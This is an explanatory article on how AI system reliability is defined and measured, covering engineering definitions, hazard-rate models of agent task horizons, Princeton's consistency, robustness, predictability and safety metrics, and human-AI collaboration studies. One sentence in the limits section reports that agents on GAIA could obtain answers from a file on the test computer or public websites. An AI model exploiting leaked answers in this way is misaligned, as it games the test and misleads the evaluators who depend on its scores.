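# How the reliability of an AI system is defined and measured for a given task and a given group of users

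## What reliability means for an AI system

The reliability of an AI system is the degree to which people can depend on it to do what they require. The idea comes from engineering, where manufacturers of pumps or aircraft engines express reliability as the probability that a part will still be working after a given number of hours in a certain kind of service. Engineers and standards bodies now apply the idea to programs that read X-rays, to chatbots, and to agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. A success rate for these systems is easy to misread because it always comes from particular tasks, users and conditions, and may not hold for others.

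### The engineering definition

*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The wording goes back to a 2015 electrotechnical vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition for its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adds the goal of "overall correctness of AI system operation under the conditions of expected use" over a period that can extend to the system's whole lifetime.

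Nearly every phrase in the ISO/IEC definition leaves something to be specified. "As required" implies that someone has set a requirement. To apply "without failure", the evaluators have to list the events that count as failures before the test. The notes to the definition allow the time interval to be expressed in hours, operating cycles or distance, provided that the unit is clear. The "given conditions" include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance.

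That list does not include users, although the same vocabulary's definition of usability includes "specified users". An evaluator who doesn't count users among the conditions can therefore meet the letter of the standard without specifying who used the system. NIST's "expected use" comes closer to including them, since a use implies a user. The omission does little harm for a lift motor, but a chatbot's input is whatever its user types, so the user makes up a large part of the conditions.

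ISO/IEC also list a shorter definition for cybersecurity, "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which includes neither conditions nor a period. It is close to everyday speech, but nobody could calculate a figure from it. Under the longer definition, reliability can be calculated as the probability that a system does what people require of it, without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. A failure is any event that the evaluators defined in advance as falling short of the requirement.

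The difficult part of defining reliability for an AI system is specifying the performance required of it. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) observe that definitions of reliability differ little between ordinary technical systems and AI, while definitions of performance differ a good deal. Laws, standards and customers determine what a valve has to do, for example, but there is no standard performance metric for AI. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, and Flehmig and colleagues settle for the share of tasks that the system completes.

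The required function has also expanded. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) traces it from making consistent predictions, to producing factual and appropriate text or images, to planning and interacting safely with people in open-ended settings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies a stricter rule that counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning that led to it was invalid. Some buyers will care only about the answer. Evaluators can use either standard if they state it along with the operating envelope, which is the range of tasks, inputs, users, tools and surroundings that the reliability claim covers.

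### Operator, user and affected person

Deciding who sets the reliability requirement involves distinguishing between the operator, the user and the affected person. For example, when a hospital installs a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hospital is the operator. It connects the program to its patient records, chooses how sensitive the alarm should be and is responsible for keeping the program running. The nurse who enters the observations and acts on the alarm is the user. The patient, who doesn't use the program but bears the consequences, is the affected person.

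The hospital's technical staff, the nurse and the patient might each call a different event a failure. The staff will think first of an outage, the nurse of the twentieth false alarm of the night, and the patient of the infection that went unnoticed. What happens to the patient depends on the human-AI system, which consists of the program, the nurse and the procedures that turn an alarm into treatment. Pan and colleagues describe how such a system can fail even though no part of it seems to have failed. For example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

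One person can be both user and affected person, for example when asking a chatbot about their own chest pain. The labels for these roles differ between fields. NIST writes of "deployers" and "end users", while Flehmig and colleagues use "human operator" for the person who watches over an agent and steps in. Military texts often call the user the "operator", meaning the soldier or officer at the console. The armed force that fields the system would correspond to the hospital.

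### Reliability over time and reliability per use

Engineers write reliability over time as R(t) = P(T > t), the probability that the time of the first failure, T, is later than t. R(t) starts at or near 1 and falls. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a system that has survived so far will fail in the next instant. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt).

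Reliability per use is the probability p that the system meets the requirement on a single use. If uses are independent, the probability of n uses without a failure is pⁿ. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 uses without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance.

Repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent, though, because some tasks are beyond a system and others are easy for it. The research organisation METR gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes each mixed task half the time, its overall success rate is 50%, but the chance that two attempts at the same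 task both succeed is about 42%, compared with 25% if the attempts were independent.

A chatbot's reliability should be measured per use, because the chatbot does not wear out between questions. Evaluators must still decide whether a use is one answer or a whole conversation. A diagnostic tool's reliability should also be measured per use, with each case as a use and with missed disease and false alarms counted separately. The "given time interval" still matters for systems that do not decay, because updates can change them, so each reliability figure needs a date. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that the same input can produce a different output after an update, and that clinicians who have learned over months when to trust a tool may keep relying on habits that fitted the old version.

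Measuring the reliability of an agent that runs for days requires R(t), the probability that it runs without failure until time t. A single success rate doesn't show whether the agent tends to fail in the first hour or the fiftieth, which the person supervising it needs to know. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls, similar to miles for a self-driving car.

The best-known attempt to draw such a curve for agents uses METR's time horizons. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR's fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human expert would need fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, the horizon works like a half-life,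 so an agent has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or roughly a third of it for 80% and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), in which k = 1 means a constant hazard and a smaller k means a hazard that falls as the task goes on. He found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data almost equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain".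 METR publishes no 99% figure; measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The apparent fall in hazard may come from differences between tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from hazards that differ between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half 60%. Average success is 65% on one-hour tasks and 48.5% on two-hour tasks, whereas a constant 35% chance of failure per hour on every task would give 42% on two-hour tasks. The pooled hazard therefore appears to fall, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

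Running each task more than once helps test whether the hazard is constant. In Zhao's model, if it is, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If two successes on the shorter task are more likely than one on the longer task, that suggests a rising hazard. A parallel analysis that Zhao cites corrected METR's data along these lines and found a rising hazard. This method still assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiments on two open models count against that assumption, because the models' accuracy on the shared first steps dropped in all four experiments when they had to carry out twice as many steps.

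So the same data have supported a constant, a falling and a rising hazard. METR stresses that t in these curves measures the difficulty of a task, not the agent's running time, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR also regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Anyone who wants to measure R(t) for an agent that works for a week will have to record long runs, with checkpoints, and note when failures happen.

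### Accuracy, capability, robustness, calibration and safety

Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, and the test cases resemble those in daily use, then accuracy and reliability per use are the same number. They can differ when the task requires more than a right answer, such as an answer by a certain time. A program that reads 97 of 100 scans correctly, but delivers half of its readings after the surgeon has begun to operate, is accurate but not reliable for that surgeon.

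Capability is what a system can achieve. An agent that repairs a corrupted database in three attempts out of ten has an impressive capability, but it is too unreliable to work on the database unsupervised. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating range. A simple drug-interaction checker that covers fifty common medicines might be an example.

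Robustness is the ability to maintain performance as conditions vary, whereas a reliability figure applies only to one stated set of conditions. Dictation software may be very reliable in a quiet consulting room but fail on a noisy ward. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A system that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong in 40% of cases.

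Researchers do not all use the term "reliability" in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency, robustness and calibration as parts of reliability, and they measure it in agents with twelve metrics. They want these metrics to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails a task on every run counts as perfectly consistent, even though its reliability on that task is zero under the engineering definition.

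ISO/IEC defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A system can be reliable without being safe. For example, dosing software on a children's ward could apply an adult formula exactly as specified. It would perform as required every time, but every dose would be dangerous. Testing the software against its requirement would not reveal the fault, because the requirement itself is wrong.

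Suppose a program is required to read every scan but refers four in ten to a radiologist. It is unreliable by that requirement, but it is safe as long as a radiologist is available to take over, which may not be the case at night. Pan and colleagues would count a justified handover as reliable behaviour. The difference again depends on how the requirement is worded, because the same program would meet a requirement to "read the scan or refer it".

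Safety targets often look like reliability figures because engineers state them as failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target measures reliability over time but counts only catastrophic failures, so an aircraft could meet it even if minor equipment, such as its reading lights, failed every day.

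### Reliable tests and valid tests

Psychologists call a test reliable if a person who takes it twice gets about the same score both times. In classical test theory, an observed score X is a true score T plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between people, ρ = σ²(T)/σ²(X). A test is valid if its score reflects what the tester wants to know. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a tape measure gives the same head circumference every time, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of intelligence. Low reliability also limits validity, because the correlation between a test score and any outcome cannot exceed √ρ.

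Engineers use "reliability" to describe a system, while psychologists use it to describe the instrument that measures the system. If a chatbot repeatedly scores 20 out of 100 on a medical examination, the result is very repeatable, but the chatbot is still a very poor adviser.

AI evaluation needs both senses. A benchmark has the weaknesses of any test, and Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge that marks the answers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) applied item-response theory to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than the shorter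 ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem of validity, and running the same tasks more times would not fix it.

NIST puts "valid and reliable" under one heading, but takes its definition of validation from quality management, where it means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST also asks that measures of accuracy demonstrate external validity, which is the extent to which a result holds for people and conditions outside the test. A medical chatbot can get the same score on a benchmark of exam questions every time, but that score doesn't show how well it would respond to a frightened parent who leaves out half the symptoms.

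## Measures of an AI system tested without its users

Developers can measure much of an AI system's behaviour before anyone uses it. They give the system a set of tasks, let a program mark the results, and repeat this as many times as their budget allows. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made one of the most detailed attempts to measure reliability this way. Their twelve metrics fall under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

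The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model call tools and returns the results to it. The resulting agents attempted two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. The team used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, a subset of the benchmark. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline bookings and refunds for customers played by another language model. A program then checks whether the airline's database ended up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

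Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 0.2. No human customers or airline staff took part, so the tests did not measure how much the results depend on context.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeded at a task. A task scores 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 0.5. A system that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. A task's score is easier to interpret as 2a − 1, where a is the probability that two runs have the same outcome. At p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time, which again gives 0.64.

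The metric can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. The first is easier to work with because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

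With only five runs, the formula overstates consistency on average. A system that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. A three-two split scores 0.04, a four-one split 0.36 and a unanimous result 1. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.2. With K independent runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. The second term is the bias, which is largest for the least consistent agents. For five runs, multiplying the score by five, subtracting one and dividing by four removes the bias, which turns a score of 0.60 into 0.50.

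The study's preprint had a more serious problem. Its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome, as the team explains on the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. The outcome consistency figures of 30% to 75% in early accounts of the study are now obsolete.

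Three more metrics compare how an agent reaches its result in different runs. The first compares how often the agent uses each type of action, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. An agent that searches, reads and calculates on one run, but reads, searches and calculates on the next, scores 1 for the types of action and 0.33 for their order. The third, resource consistency, is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the amount used of a resource, such as time or money, divided by the mean amount, and averaged over the types of resource.

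High consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, and advise leaving out any metric that conflicts with the system's purpose.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two other common measures use repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Researchers average both over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running automatic tests. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that presented the airline benchmark, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an airline, for example, can't issue several refunds and keep only the correct one.

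For a single task with independent attempts, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. The two measures move far apart as k grows:

| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Failing a task every time raises an agent's outcome consistency but not its pass^k. Pass^k is therefore closer to reliability in the engineering sense, but it measures repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 has a pass^8 of 60%. If a user gave it eight of those 100 tasks at random, it would complete all eight less than 2% of the time, because almost all such sets include a task it cannot do.

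Researchers also estimate pass^k in different ways, so identical runs can lead to very different published figures. If an agent has c successes in n runs, the *τ-bench* estimator divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, this gives 60% for pass^2 and zero for pass^5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, instead uses (c/n)^k, which gives 33% for pass^5. This avoids an automatic zero whenever c is smaller than k, but the estimate is too high on average.

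Succeeding or failing on every one of a few runs is weak evidence of an agent's true success rate. An agent with a 90% success rate will succeed on all five of five runs 59% of the time, and an agent with a 20% success rate will fail all five 33% of the time. The usual standard error is zero when every run has the same result, even though the true success rate need not be exactly one or zero (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026).

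In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. Chance also affects ordinary benchmark scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks and found that an agent's score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

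Some of this variation remained when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. The rounding error in a sum depends on the order in which a computer adds the numbers, and that order can change with the load on a server. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the run.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

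The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that drops from 20% to 15%. For prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite instructions the way a hurried person might type them, with typos, abbreviations and endings like "latest census pls". For environment robustness, they changed the format of data but not its content, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM. For fault robustness, they made tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar problems.

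With the fault rate set to 0.2, the agent receives an error on only about 2% of calls, if the test software works as the team's published pseudocode describes. The software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls therefore has about a 65% chance of receiving no errors, so a high score for fault robustness is not strong evidence that it copes well with faults.

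Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated three scores from the answers:

- **Calibration** is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, after grouping tasks by confidence.
- **Discrimination** is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5.
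- **The Brier score**, in their version, is 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures, and its Brier score is 0.79. The other reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.88, but its Brier score is higher, at 0.97. An operator could send every low-confidence result to a person to check.

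For safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each task for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each task with a violation, where low severity weighs 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and that average weight.

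The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The team left safety out because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four minor violations. The team also published the number of violations at each severity level, which is more useful for judging whether an agent is dangerous.

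Equal weights are hard to defend for every application. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about varying costs, and that correlated metrics might count the same property twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the Princeton measures but keeps them separate, and evaluators set a minimum for each before the test. This seems better for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because good robustness then can't make up for poor compliance. Pan and colleagues would add two headings, recoverability (how quickly people can detect and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions).

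### What the Princeton study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Violations became rarer, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

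Discrimination followed a different pattern from calibration. It generally improved on τ-bench, though most models' confidence scores there were still almost useless for identifying failures. On GAIA it stagnated, and it got worse in some recent models. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57, which means its confidence scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its failures.

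Most agents handled injected faults and changed formats well but were less robust to reworded prompts. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while on τ-bench most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed. The team's explanation is that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

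The same model can score quite differently on the two benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, and an overall reliability of 0.79 and 0.89. Its robustness is nearly the same on both, at 0.95 and 0.97. Averaging the two benchmarks would hide how much less consistent GPT-5.5 is on open-ended research than on airline bookings.

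Reliability scores have grown slowly partly because of how the metrics treat failure. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, because it nearly always failed. The agent that answered 79.2% correctly had the same outcome consistency, though by the engineering definition it is about six times as reliable per use on these questions. The Princeton result is good evidence that agents' failures have not become much more orderly, but it is not evidence that agents complete tasks only slightly more dependably than they did two years ago.

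In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered only the 15 models in the final paper. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May, and the team had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The study therefore doesn't show whether the trend has continued in the stronger models released since.

Newer evidence, which covers only consistency, shows that models still gave inconsistent results, some much more than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reran 50 tasks under the same conditions and found that scores varied between runs on 18% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, 24 had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 had a success in all five.

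### Limits and the redundancy objection

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that a different scaffold could produce a different profile. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. GPT-4o's safety judgments may be wrong. Self-reported confidence is a crude signal, but the team used it because ordinary customers have no access to the models' internal workings.

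Errors in a benchmark can distort these metrics more than they distort accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in a correct solution looks overconfident. Predictability scores rose for almost every agent when the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. On GAIA, the team found that agents could get the answers from a file on the test computer or from public websites, and it blocked access to both for the final version. It also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet, which would have made them look perfectly consistent on those tasks.

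The team presents the metrics as a working way to measure agents' behaviour, without claiming to redefine reliability. An engineering failure rate would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, which the researchers argue agents do not yet have.

A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability are redundant because a sufficiently capable system will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's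 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same team, makes the same point and asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of testing instead of an optional setting.

The objection is stronger for some metrics than for others. Outcome consistency can never be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy over the same runs, so an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96. Measuring outcome consistency separately therefore adds little when accuracy is near 100%. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because an agent could answer every question correctly in its original wording and still fail when someone rephrases it. It does not guarantee compliance either, because an agent can change the right booking without first checking who is asking.

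The accuracy an AI system needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before it no longer mattered how it failed. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, though they admit that extending the trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability within three years. At 99% accuracy, an airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would get 100 wrong, and without good discrimination the airline would have no easy way to find them.

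## Whether reliability can be assessed apart from context

The airline agent's 99% is an average over the requests that come in on ordinary days. In a week of snowstorms, when most customers need complicated rebookings instead of seat changes, the same agent might get far more than 100 requests a day wrong, although nothing about the agent has changed. Examples like this are the usual grounds for saying that nobody can assess an AI system's reliability apart from its context. The argument runs as follows:

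1. A system succeeds more often on some kinds of case than on others.
2. The mix of cases differs from one use to another.
3. Success also depends on who uses the system.
4. Therefore, no single reliability figure holds for all of a system's uses.

An AI system's reliability can depend on context because the mix of cases varies, even if all users are alike, or because users differ, even if they all bring the same cases.

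### A ranking that depends on the mix

Suppose two systems, A and B, extract the amounts from invoices. A succeeds on 98% of printed invoices and 60% of handwritten ones, while B succeeds on 93% and 85%. If a share h of the invoices is handwritten, A's overall success rate is 98 − 38h percent and B's is 93 − 8h percent.

| Share of hard cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% |
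| 10% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| One in six | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Half | 79% | 89% |
| All | 60% | 85% |

A software company whose invoices are 10% handwritten should buy A, and a builders' merchant whose invoices are 50% handwritten should buy B. If the merchant relied on the software company's test results, it would buy A and expect about 6 errors per 100 invoices, but it would get 21.

If a share d of the cases changes from one kind to another, the overall success rate changes by at most d times the gap between the system's success rates on its best and worst kinds of case. Going from 10% to 50% handwritten invoices lowers A's success rate by 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 percentage points, but B's by only 3.2. If either the gap or the change in the mix of cases is close to zero, a single figure is enough.

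### How much cases and their mix differ

An AI system's reliability often differs widely between kinds of case within the same subject. According to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. A buyer who asked only how reliable the model was "at maths" could get either answer. Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use, reporting in its January 2026 Economic Index report that Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer.

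Progress in AI could weaken this premise, because the mix of routine and hard cases matters less as success rates on both approach 100%. Whether it stops mattering depends on the stakes. If a system succeeds on 99.99% of routine cases and 99.9% of hard ones, changing the mix can move its overall success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. Few invoice departments would notice that change, but it could make failures ten times as common, which would matter a great deal in a system that controls a train.

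An older version of the argument relied on the weakness of AI. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, held that machines cannot sense the context in which people use them, and predicted that neural networks were unlikely to reach the level of human experts. That prediction was wrong, but the column's advice to test a system under the conditions in which it will work is still sound. The invoice example supports that advice without assuming that either system is bad at reading context.

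The premise that the mix of cases differs between uses is hard to dispute. MITRE's *The Cult of AI*, a collection of AI failures, describes an Uber self-driving car programmed to recognise pedestrians only at or near crosswalks. That might work in a town where people cross only at crosswalks, but not in one where they cross anywhere. The mix can also change while the product stays the same. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people were using its Claude.ai chat service for a wider range of purposes than before, and that coding work was still moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows.

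Differences between contexts matter only where they correlate with differences in the system's success. An invoice reader's reliability figure from a firm that gets most of its invoices on Mondays also applies to a firm that gets most of them on Fridays, unless something about Friday's invoices makes them harder to read.

One response is to publish a success rate for each kind of case and let buyers apply their own weights. A's 98% and 60% are as useful to the builders' merchant as to the software company, and only the average is misleading. This makes much context-free assessment possible, but only if the cases within each kind are fairly uniform. "Handwritten" covers both neat capitals and a scrawl on the third carbon copy, and two firms may get different proportions of each. The success rates must also stay the same whoever uses the system.

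### Whether success depends on the user

A chatbot's success depends on its user much more than that of an invoice reader, which works about equally well whichever clerk feeds in the paper. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. After 7,336 conversations with two models, they found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it.

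In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 667 of these users. Alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. GPT-4o therefore led by 32 points without users but by only about 8 points with them, and the uncertainty ranges for the two gains overlapped.

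Users also differed in how well they worked with AI, and Riedl and Weidmann estimated that at least 38% of the variation in this skill could not be predicted from how well people did alone. An employer who knows which staff are best at a task therefore can't be certain who will be best at it with a chatbot. Both models are now old, and users would probably differ less with a current model that answers nearly all such questions correctly, at least when they can paste in the question word for word.

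The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses such as *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, to combine tasks with different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

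Two of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show how little an AI system's accuracy can reveal about how well people perform with it. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. The experiments are consistent with that, but they don't isolate the effect of skill, because the tasks also differed.

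Most of those experiments used older AI systems that could not generate text. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents carry out and regularly update. By late October it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

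These averages show that an AI system's score is a poor substitute for the score of the human-AI system. They are weaker evidence that different users get different results from the same AI. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of the type of participant. The 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, but they may also have done different tasks. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

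The way people interact with the system also matters. In the chatbot experiment, people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, contrary to the average in the meta-analyses. Riedl and Weidmann also examined an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not discuss it. These participants were less accurate than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help users catch errors, though the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

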